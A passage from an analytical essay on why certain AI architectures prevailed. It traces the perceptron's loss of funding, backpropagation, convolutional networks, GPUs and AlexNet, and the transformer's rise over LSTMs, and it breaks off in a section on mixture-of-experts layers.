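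Intelligence files support the earlier date. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, found that in March 1963, as the Navy withdrew, the CIA's photo-interpretation centre considered taking over support for the perceptron, hoping to automate some of the scanning of satellite film. A memo from the following month, the CIA's *Report on Perceptron* (1963), compares two image-recognition programmes and notes that one would end in June because the Navy could no longer fund it. The names are redacted in the released copy, but O'Connor's other documents strongly suggest that the programme due to end was the perceptron.

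The centre worked on the perceptron until 1966, when it gave its next contract for work on a different approach. In 1963 its staff had noticed that the perceptron and its relatives could recognise an object reliably only after some other process had adjusted the object's size and orientation. This practical weakness mattered to prospective users and was unrelated to the 1969 theorems.

Other explanations for Rosenblatt's loss of funding fit less well. A Cornell colleague blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have direct military relevance. Congress attached it to the Pentagon's 1970 budget, so it might explain the end of his remaining grants but not the refusals of the mid-1960s. Rosenblatt also never received a security clearance, because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. But Marshall Yovits, who had managed his ONR funding, recalled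 that the Navy could still work with him.

Neither official thought more money would necessarily have helped. Yovits told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had not offered a large practical payoff, and doubted that a bigger grant would have changed much. Both men were defending decisions from some twenty years earlier. Still, a bigger perceptron would have had the same problem as a small one, because nobody knew how to train the additional layers.

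The book had more influence on what happened next. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the establishment of symbolic AI as an institution led people to read the book as proof that neural networks could go no further. Papert later blamed this reading on the habits of the field. Papert (1988) wrote that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale, and pointed out that more than half the book was about surprising things that perceptrons could do.

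By 1976, the symbolic AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were citing the lack of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. This was weak evidence, because funders had by then stopped paying for research on the main competitor. Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident in 1971, so he could not object. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* seems to have discouraged researchers from returning to neural networks, though most had left for other reasons.

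Olazaran's broader argument warrants more caution. He assumes that one side's technical superiority is a result of a scientific controversy and so cannot explain its outcome. This assumption does not affect his dates, but it underlies his claim that nothing made Minsky and Papert's pessimism more compelling than Rosenblatt's optimism. After a decade of work, the optimists still had no good training method for multilayer networks, which gave funders a reasonable ground for doubt.

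### Backpropagation

The missing method was backpropagation. A perceptron's units jump abruptly from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and gives no clue about which way to move it. Backpropagation needs units whose output rises smoothly with their total input. Working back from the mistake at the output, it gives each unit j an error signal

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ.

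Here zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and f′(zⱼ) is how steeply the unit's output responds to that input. The sum runs over the units k that unit j feeds, with each one's error signal multiplied by the connection weight wⱼₖ. A unit therefore gets a large error signal if it strongly influenced other units with large error signals. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the output of the unit it comes from.

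Backpropagation saves time by computing the corrections for all the weights in one backward pass, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network forwards once or twice. Nudging each weight separately to see whether the result improved would take a million trials for a single round of corrections in a network with a million weights.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently, and secondary accounts disagree about when. Hooker, for instance, dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. The dates differ partly because accounts may count theses, journal articles or reprints. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis and published it in a journal in 1976. He wanted to trace how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a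 related method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later proposed it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known version in Nature in 1986, and an anthology reprinted it in 1988. They showed that the hidden layers, those between input and output, could learn useful features that nobody had specified.

The procedure was available a year after *Perceptrons* came out, but it was in a thesis about rounding errors, and few people were looking for a way to train multilayer networks. It took sixteen years to become widely known among researchers who could use it.

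### Convolutional networks

An object can appear anywhere in a picture, and an ordinary neural network has to learn to recognise it separately in each position. This problem had troubled the CIA's photo-interpreters. Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, addressed it with the neocognitron, which he published in 1980. The neocognitron used copies of the same small feature detector all over the image, and later layers combined the detected features into larger shapes while tolerating small shifts in position.

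A convolutional network uses the same detector on every patch of an image. An image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 784 overlapping 5-by-5 patches (28 × 28). If each patch had its own detector, the network would have to learn 19,600 weights, but if all of them share one, it has to learn only 25. Sharing reduces the memory the network needs and the number of examples it takes to train.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined Fukushima's architecture with backpropagation, which Fukushima had not used, in a network that read handwritten postal codes. Banks later used LeCun's networks to read cheques. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the basic architecture and training method of the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

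### Languages and machines for symbolic AI

Symbolic AI had much better tools in this period. Its researchers mostly wrote in Lisp, a language for manipulating lists of symbols, or Prolog, in which a program consists of logical facts and rules. A rule such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis" takes a line or two in either language. Hooker notes that until the mid-1990s, teachers expected AI students to master at least one. Neural networks consist mostly of arithmetic on large tables of numbers, which was cumbersome in both languages, so most neural network researchers used lower-level languages such as C++. Convenient software came later, with Matlab in 1992 and Torch, an ancestor of PyTorch, in 2002.

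Companies also built computers specifically for symbolic AI. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold workstations that ran Lisp quickly and came with sophisticated programming tools. Their customers were building expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to tasks such as diagnosing diseases or configuring computers. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments contributed through the US Strategic Computing Initiative and Japan's Fifth Generation project.

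Even with this support, the boom collapsed. Expert systems were unreliable outside the narrow area their rules covered, they could not learn, and their rules were expensive to write and keep up to date. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and these soon overtook the specialised Lisp machines at a far lower price.

The collapse is evidence against a strong form of lock-in. A technology with its own chips, languages, companies and trained graduates lost its position within about ten years because it did not do what its customers needed. But its failure did little to help neural networks at first, because the computers that replaced the Lisp machines were just as poorly suited to them.

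### The second decline

Neural networks became popular again after 1986, but by the late 1990s many machine-learning researchers preferred other methods. Hooker attributes much of this shift to hardware. An ordinary processor, or CPU, executes instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. This suits programs with many branching decisions, but a neural network needs the same simple operation performed on thousands of numbers at once. A CPU running one spends much of its time waiting for data. Hinton and others had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks would need highly parallel machines.

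Some groups built chips for neural networks in the early 1990s, but these were expensive to revise and had no mass market. CPUs roughly kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A specialised chip that took three years to design might be little faster than the CPUs available by the time it was ready.

The networks themselves were also hard to train. The units most commonly used at the time have a slope f′ of at most 0.25, so if the weights are around 1, the error signal shrinks to a quarter or less at each layer it passes back through. After ten layers, it is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. Support vector machines, which other researchers at Bell Laboratories introduced in the 1990s, avoided this problem. They had fewer settings to adjust, training always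 reached the best solution for the chosen settings, and they did well on the small datasets then available. In 1998 they often worked better than neural networks, and a researcher could have chosen them for that reason alone, regardless of fashion.

### Graphics chips and the 2012 contest

A small community kept working on neural networks. In 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme under Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, which held regular meetings for researchers including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The funding was modest, but the programme gave people who had trouble publishing on the subject a reason to continue and somewhere to share results. In 2006, Hinton's group showed how to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived some interest in the field. Later researchers found simpler methods and mostly stopped using this one, so the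 programme's more lasting contribution was probably to keep experienced people in the field.

The hardware for training neural networks came from video games. To draw a scene, a graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same calculation for many points at once, which is close to what a neural network requires. Researchers began training networks on GPUs in the early 2000s, and Nvidia made its chips much easier to program for general purposes in 2007. Millions of people had already paid for the development of these chips by buying games hardware, whereas the specialised chips of the 1990s had lacked a mass market.

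Two experiments show how much difference this made. In 2012, Google researchers trained a network of about a billion connections on images from YouTube videos, without telling it what the images contained. One of its units came to respond to cats' faces. The experiment took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores between them. A year later, a group from Stanford and Nvidia reported that it could train networks of this size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. (Hooker describes the second system as two CPU cores and four GPUs, which probably refers to just one of the machines.)

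The ImageNet contest produced the result that changed most people's minds. ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009, after paying online workers to label them. The contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each new photograph, and its error rate was the share for which all five were wrong.

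In 2012, Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, that had eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. The entry averaged several networks, some trained on additional ImageNet photographs, while a single network had an error rate of about 18 percent. Either figure was a very large improvement for one year.

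AlexNet had the same basic structure as LeCun's network of 1989, along with some newer techniques. Its units passed positive inputs through unchanged, so their slope was 1 and the error signal did not shrink in the way described above. AlexNet also switched off a random half of the units in some layers during training, which discouraged it from memorising examples. Krizhevsky trained each network for five or six days on two graphics cards made for games. He and his co-authors wrote that faster cards and larger datasets would improve the results further.

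In March 2013, Google bought DNNresearch, the company Hinton had formed with the two students. DNNresearch had no products, so Google was mostly paying for three people who knew how to train these networks. Other technology companies had also bid for it, and within a few years most of the large ones had their own deep-learning groups.

The order of events matters for the argument about influential laboratories. Google had more computing power than any university, but had used it on a different kind of neural network experiment. Three academics carried out the decisive run on equipment that a hobbyist could afford. Companies invested after that result, and their money made neural networks spread faster, but it was not the reason researchers chose them.

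### Whether institutions or missing hardware caused the delay

The evidence points to different causes of the delay at different times. If institutions were responsible, there should be a period when neural networks could have worked and lacked only money or respectability. If chips and data were responsible, well-supported attempts should have fallen short before the necessary chips and data arrived, and success should have followed soon after.

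A computer of the 1970s could have trained the few units needed for XOR, and Linnainmaa had written down the procedure by 1970. Hardware was therefore not the main reason it took until 1986 to show that a multilayer network could learn. Researchers were slow to apply the procedure to neural networks, partly because symbolic AI had most of the funding and students, and partly because many people believed that Minsky and Papert had already settled whether such networks could learn. A larger field would probably have found the method sooner, although three funded groups had worked on neural networks in the 1960s without finding it.

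The argument that inadequate hardware held neural networks back is much stronger for the period after 1986. If Krizhevsky's two graphics cards together sustained a trillion operations per second for five and a half days, one training run took roughly 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A workstation capable of 100 million operations per second, a good speed for the early 1990s, would have needed about 150 years. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used, which ran at 4,000 operations per second according to O'Connor, would have needed more than three million years.

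LeCun's experience also suggests that institutional support was not enough. He worked at one of the best-funded industrial laboratories, and his networks were a commercial success, but they read small images of single characters and did not scale to ordinary photographs. Progress was quick once suitable chips and data existed. AlexNet came five years after GPUs became easy to program and only three years after the release of ImageNet. If prejudice against neural networks had still been the main barrier, AlexNet would probably have taken longer to appear.

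Better techniques could have improved neural networks earlier. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a similarly small set of digits. By adding methods developed since then and training for longer, he cut its error rate by more than half without making the network slower to use. Inventing those methods did not require a new kind of chip, so a larger research community might have found some of them in the 1990s. They would have improved the recognition of handwritten digits but would not have produced a network like AlexNet.

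A defender of the institutional explanation could reply that chips and data result from investment, and that suitable hardware might have arrived sooner if governments had backed neural networks in the 1970s as they backed symbolic AI. This argument is more plausible for data than for chips. Someone could have paid to label a large collection of photographs well before 2009, although this would have been harder before people started posting so many online. Chips depended on manufacturing progress across the electronics industry, and AI was too small a customer to speed it up. Lisp machine makers had a healthy market and government support but still could not keep ahead of general-purpose computers.

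The neglect of neural networks therefore probably delayed the training method by about a decade and success at scale by much less, but prevented neither. Symbolic AI lost its dominance despite its long head start, and a team of three overturned the consensus about image recognition with less than a week of computing. They could do so because a convincing test had become cheap by 2012, and because everyone in the contest used the same data and the same measure of success.

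## The transformer at Google and OpenAI

Like AlexNet, the transformer first outperformed rival designs after a training run that a university could have afforded. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a design for machine translation. The team, most of them at Google, trained the larger version in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. Within about three years, the transformer was the standard design for language models. Researchers have since retrained the design it replaced under controlled conditions, which makes it easier than in the perceptron's case to check how much of the transformer's rise was due to merit.

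### How attention works

A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which may be parts of words.) Attention updates each word's vector with information from the other words. The model multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, scores how relevant the second word is to the first. The full operation is

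Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one per row, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total for that row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Without it, nearly all the weight could fall on one word, and the network would learn very slowly.

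Take the sentence "the cat slept", with invented numbers and dₖ = 4. This is the calculation for "slept":

| Word | Dot product with the query of "slept" | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| cat | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| slept | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The weighted average of the values is about (6.7, 2.4), so the result for "slept" is mostly information about the cat. A transformer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, because a single average would mix different relationships together. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and both steps repeat over many layers. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds information about position to each vector.

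### Why a transformer trains in parallel

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory of fixed size forward:

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ).

Here xₜ is the vector for word t, hₜ is the memory after that word, W and U are learned matrices, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The network must compute h₉₉₉ before h₁₀₀₀, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual recurrent network in 2017, adds gates that control what the memory keeps, but it must also process the words in order.

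A transformer layer processes all positions in a text in parallel. The whole text is available during training, so the model can predict every token at once. A mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero so that the model cannot copy the token it is predicting. The layers still run in order, but their number does not grow with the length of the text. This advantage applies to training, but a trained transformer generates text one token at a time because each token depends on those before it.

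This arrangement suits accelerators. At each step, a recurrent network multiplies its weights by a single vector for each text it is processing, which leaves much of the chip idle unless it can process many texts at once. A transformer multiplies its weights by a large matrix that covers every position. The hardware of 2017 also influenced details of the design. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product over an older way of scoring relevance partly because it could use highly optimised code for matrix multiplication, although the two methods need similar amounts of computation in theory.

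The drawback of attention is that it has to compare every word with every other. For n words represented by vectors of d entries, attention needs on the order of n²d operations per layer, and recurrence needs on the order of nd². With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, but ten times as much for a text of 5,120 words. Translation systems worked sentence by sentence, so the extra arithmetic for long texts hardly mattered at first.

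### Fast weights and attention before 2017

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a close relative of attention in the early 1990s. In his "fast weight" systems, one network learned to change the weights of another as it read its input. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed the connection by removing the softmax from attention. The output for word i is then

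yᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · qᵢ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qᵢ = Wᵢqᵢ, with Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ,

where the sums run over all words up to i. The model no longer has to store each key and value. It can add them to a single matrix W of fixed size, which is essentially Schmidhuber's old rule. He has an interest in claiming priority, but the algebra is easy to check.

The softmax applies an exponential to each score separately, so the sum no longer collapses into one matrix and the model has to keep every key and value. That takes more memory as the text grows, but it avoids a limit on the version without softmax. If keys have 64 entries, at most 64 of them can be fully distinct, and beyond that number the associations stored in the single matrix start to interfere with each other.

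University researchers introduced attention to machine translation. Early neural translators compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a vector for every source word and took a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. For English to French, this raised the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8. A version trained for longer reached 28.5. A conventional system still scored higher overall, at 33.3, but the longer-trained version slightly outperformed it on sentences without rare words.

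In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), Luong, Pham and Manning at Stanford tried simpler forms of attention and gained 5 BLEU points over systems without it. Both groups still used recurrent networks. By 2016, other researchers were applying attention among the words of a single text, a few of them without recurrence.

### What the 2017 paper added

Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with this "self-attention", and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling by √dₖ and the use of several heads. The team's main contribution was to show that attention alone, without recurrence or convolution, could beat the best translation systems. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S had already removed recurrence for the same reason, to train in parallel, but relied on convolutions. These are the results for English to German:

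| Model | BLEU | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system (GNMT) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Facebook's ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat ConvS2S at English-to-German translation with about a third of the training computation. At English-to-French translation, it scored 38.1 BLEU, below ConvS2S at 40.5, while the large transformer scored 41.8.

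"Attention Is All You Need" estimates the computation used to train each model by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each GPU (9.5 trillion operations per second for the GPUs that trained the transformer). If a recurrent network left half of a chip idle, the estimate still counted the idle half. This is the right measure for someone paying for GPUs, but it mixes the quality of a design with how well the design suits the chips.

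### From translation to GPT-3

Google released the transformer's code, and in early 2018 its researchers published a simplified version for generating text. OpenAI used this version in its first GPT model in June 2018, training it to predict the next token in a collection of books and then adapting it to particular tasks. OpenAI had tried a similar approach in 2017 with a recurrent network trained on Amazon reviews. When it replaced GPT's transformer with an LSTM, the average score fell by 5.6 points. This gave OpenAI its own evidence in favor of the transformer, though it had tested only a single small LSTM.

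Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and it led many language benchmarks. Google trained BERT on its TPUs and released the weights, so anyone with a single GPU could adapt it. The TPU came before the transformer, and Google's engineers reported that LSTMs made up 29 percent of its use in mid-2016. The chip suited any design built from large matrix multiplications, and it suited the transformer better than the LSTM.

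In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computation grow. They also compared transformers with LSTMs on passages of about 1,000 tokens. LSTMs predicted the first tokens as well as transformers did, but stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving. This gave OpenAI a reason to spend more on transformers in particular. Microsoft had announced a model with 17 billion parameters by February, and in May OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

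The design then spread beyond text. *Vision Transformer*, from Google, cut a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and treated them like words. Researchers at MIT did much the same with pictures of sound frequencies. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues that this reuse shows convergence within AI, not that images, sound and language need the same structure. Results on images support that caution. Google's vision model did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, and pulled ahead after training on a private collection of 300 million images. In 2023, a group at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on a similarly large budget and they matched the transformers, so part of the transformer's lead in vision had come from the resources behind it.

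### Which decisions belonged to one laboratory

The decisions most likely to have changed the path of the field were Google's decision to drop both recurrence and convolution from translation models and OpenAI's tenfold increase in model size with GPT-3. If Google's team had chosen differently, another architecture might have spread. OpenAI's choice mainly affected how soon someone built a very large model, since Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were also increasing the size of theirs.

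Several groups reached the other main ideas separately. Montreal and Stanford developed attention for translation, and DeepMind and Facebook were looking for ways to train in parallel. In early 2018, researchers at fast.ai and the Allen Institute for AI used LSTMs to show that a model trained on ordinary text could be adapted to many tasks. GPT and BERT applied the same idea to transformers.

Adoption after 2018 is harder to classify. Many companies chose the transformer after running their own tests, but they used code and weights that Google had released, and they could see what their competitors were doing.

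### Chips built for transformers

Accelerators have since become more specialised. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, from 2022, include a "Transformer Engine" that speeds up matrix multiplication by using less precise numbers where it can. It also helps other architectures that consist mainly of such multiplications. In its Blackwell Ultra chips of 2025, Nvidia doubled the speed of the exponentials in softmax, which helps standard attention much more than designs without softmax. Both generations can still run other architectures.

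Two start-ups have designed much less flexible chips. Etched announced Sohu in 2024 as a chip that could run transformers of different sizes but not convolutional or recurrent networks. In February 2026, Taalas presented a chip with a single model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, built into its circuits. Customers can adjust the length of text it handles and add small sets of extra weights, but they need a new chip to change the model.

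The start-ups' chips run trained models, but laboratories still train on flexible hardware, so they can test a new architecture without these chips. The chips matter later, when a company deciding what to sell compares the new design with a transformer that specialised chips can run very cheaply. General-purpose accelerators still dominate, so this is mostly a reason to expect stronger lock-in to the transformer if specialised chips succeed.

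### How much better than an LSTM?

Dubach (2026) writes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the transformer won "because it parallelized well on GPUs". If hardware were the whole explanation, most of the transformer's advantage should disappear in a comparison that counts arithmetic operations and ignores how quickly a chip performs them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made such a comparison. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted curves of the form

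L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

L is the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, and C is the number of operations used in training. The 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect model. The exponent α was 0.093 for a transformer with modern components and 0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss, the LSTM therefore needs more computation than the transformer by a factor proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. This factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

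| Point of comparison | Computation the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29 times |
| An LSTM trained with 2017 levels of computation (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| An LSTM trained with 2023 levels, against an early-style transformer (extrapolated) | 352 times |

Later improvements to the transformer explain little of this growth. When the researchers reversed four of them, including the normalisation method and how the model represents position, α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

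The extrapolations are sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. Changing that gap by 25 percent in either direction moved the estimated gain from all innovations up to 2023 from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, and another way of making the same change gave a far wider range. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. It had only one layer, although two layers did worse, and training propagated its errors back only 32 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale LSTMs and accept that extensive tuning might bring the LSTM closer to the transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, so even a careful comparison today partly reflects the advantage of early backing.

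*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives a lower estimate, based on a statistical model fitted to data on 103 transformers and 127 other published language models. It puts the transformer's gain at about sevenfold, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Gundlach's group attributes a figure of 60 to the same paper, so these estimates are far from settled.

Even so, the hardware explanation is incomplete. The gap of 8 to 29 times was measured in operations, so idle chips cannot account for it, and better tuning would have to help a great deal to close it. The transformer was probably a substantially better design than the LSTM for large-scale language modelling, as well as a better match for GPUs. However, the LSTM was only one possible rival, and the experiment does not show how the transformer compares with designs that nobody has scaled.

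The transformer's dependence on scale also favours large laboratories. A group with little computing power would have seen a modest benefit from the transformer while a rich one saw a very large benefit. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs may do worse in small tests but better in large ones. To find them, a laboratory would have to pay for a large training run despite poor results in a small one.

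### Why most changes to the transformer fail

Researchers have proposed many modifications to the transformer, but few have been widely adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented more than 40 of them at Google in a model of about 223 million parameters. Most did not help, and those that did were usually small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase used for the test.

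Mistakes in re-implementing the techniques could explain why the codebase affected the results, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its work. All six who replied approved it. Another possible explanation is that a technique works best with the software and settings its inventors used. The researchers deliberately kept the training settings the same for every variant. This shows whether a change helps without retuning, but it puts changes that need different settings at a disadvantage.

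A recent test at Tencent reached a similar result with newer modifications. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 variants with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different random starts to see how much its scores varied by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, they found two variants that improved average accuracy on 12 benchmarks and five that reduced it. The best, a change to softmax called Softpick, raised accuracy from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. The other variant that improved accuracy failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

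Two results complicate the case for convergence, which relies on small experiments to reveal better designs. Replacing softmax with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but cut accuracy by 16 percentage points, so a laboratory that looked only at the loss would have badly misjudged the change. The variants that seemed to help at 1.2 billion parameters also ranked in a very different order at 3 billion, though most of the differences were small, so chance probably explains some of the change in ranking.

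Both studies suggest that the standard transformer is hard to improve by changing one part at a time. They are weak evidence that it is the best design overall, because a design that no single change improves can still be worse than a very different one, and because the settings in both tests came from years of work on standard transformers. Zhao and colleagues also left out designs that replace attention.

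### If Google had not published the 2017 paper

Someone else would probably have found a similar architecture within a year or two. Attention was already standard in translation, and DeepMind and Facebook had working systems without recurrence. ConvS2S, which came out a month before the transformer, used attention alongside its convolutions. A researcher could have turned it into a transformer by replacing the convolutions with more attention and adding a few already published stabilising techniques. The benefit showed up in a three-day run on a public benchmark, so the discovery did not depend on the resources of a company like Google.

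Recurrent networks were also becoming easier to train in parallel. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe several designs from 2017 and 2018, including the Quasi-RNN and the Simple Recurrent Unit, that rest on the update

sₜ = rₜ ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ xₜ,

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The gates rₜ and iₜ, which control how much old memory to keep and how much new input to add, depend only on the input. In an LSTM, they also depend on the network's previous state. Without that dependence, an algorithm can combine the updates in groups and compute all the memories in parallel, though the network loses the ability to perform some computations. A field without the transformer would have had good reason to develop these networks further, and some of today's rivals to the transformer use the same basic update.

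Progress would have been slowest if the field had continued with plain LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training computation of 4.1 times a year. If an LSTM in 2023 needed 352 times as much computation as an early transformer to perform equally well, it would have matched a transformer trained with the computation of about four years earlier. The lag would be roughly three to six years with the smaller and larger gaps between the exponents that they also tested. The actual delay would almost certainly have been shorter, because convolutional models and faster recurrent networks were available.

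It is less certain which architecture would have become standard. If Facebook had arrived first, the standard model might have combined attention with convolution. If parallel recurrent networks had received the early funding, programmers would have written kernels for them sooner, and long texts would have taken less computation to process. These networks would have been worse at recalling exact details from far back in a text, because their memory has a fixed size. Given the results with long passages, researchers would probably have added some attention to fix this. OpenAI was already training language models on unlabelled text before it had the transformer, so it might well have scaled up such a mixed design, and the field might then have spent the following years improving that design instead.

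## Mixture of experts and capsule networks, two Google projects of 2017

Google researchers published two other new designs in 2017, the year of the transformer, and Geoffrey Hinton co-authored both papers. The first, from January, described a mixture of experts, a very large network that runs only a few of its parts for each word. The second, from October, described capsule networks, which detect objects and track their position and angle. Many of the largest language models now use mixture-of-experts layers, while capsule networks have never been competitive with ordinary networks on large collections of photographs.

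The 2017 papers on mixture of experts and capsule networks both came from Google and share an author. This makes them unusually well matched for testing whether a famous researcher at a rich laboratory could establish an architecture by backing it. If so, both architectures should have spread.

### Choosing two experts out of eight

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. Several small networks each learned to handle part of a problem, and a gating network weighted their answers. This mixture was the whole model, whereas in 2013 David Eigen and colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network.

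Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, kept the layers but ran only a few experts for each input. Six of the seven authors worked at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, and the seventh was at Jagiellonian University in Cracow. The output of their layer is

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where x is the vector for a word, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives it. The gating network scores every expert, keeps the k highest scores and applies softmax to those alone. All other experts get a weight of exactly zero, so the computer can skip them.

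Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are eight experts, k is 2, and the scores are 1.0, 0.3, 2.0, −0.5, 0.1, 0.8, −1.1 and 0.4. Experts 3 and 1 have the highest scores. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so

y = 0.73 E₃(x) + 0.27 E₁(x).

If each expert has a million parameters, the layer stores eight million but uses only two million for this word. The next word may go to a different pair. The two weights change smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the gating network together with the experts.

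### Keeping the experts busy

Without correction, the gating network tends to send almost every example to the same few experts. An expert that gets more examples early on improves faster, so the gating network picks it more often, and the rest hardly learn. This is the increasing-returns process of Arthur's model inside a single network, except that the designers can intervene. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores and two penalties to the training objective, one for unequal total weights and one for unequal numbers of examples. In a test without the penalties, the most heavily loaded expert received 17.8 times the average load. With both penalties, it received 1.14 times the average, and the model also predicted text better.

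Hardware also caused problems, because accelerators work efficiently on large batches and a mixture splits each batch among its experts. If 1,024 words reach a layer with 256 experts and each word goes to four of them, an expert receives only 16 words on average. The team spread the experts over many GPUs and pooled the words from all of them. With 32 GPUs each processing 1,024 words, an expert would receive 512 words on average.

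Pooling means sending words across the network to whichever GPU holds the right expert, and a GPU may perform thousands of operations in the time it takes to send one number. An expert must therefore do a lot of arithmetic on each number it receives. The ratio of arithmetic to communication equals the width of the expert's hidden layer, so the team could raise it by widening that layer.

### The results in 2017

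The transformer did not exist yet, so Shazeer's team put its layer between two LSTM layers. These are the results on a news collection of about 829 million words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity after ten passes through the data | Operations per word | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published LSTM | 34.7 | 151 million | 59 hours on 32 GPUs |
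| Mixture, low budget | 34.1 | 8.9 million | 15 hours on 16 GPUs |
| Mixture, medium budget | 31.3 | 33.8 million | 17 hours on 32 GPUs |
| Mixture, high budget | 28.0 | 142.7 million | 47 hours on 32 GPUs |

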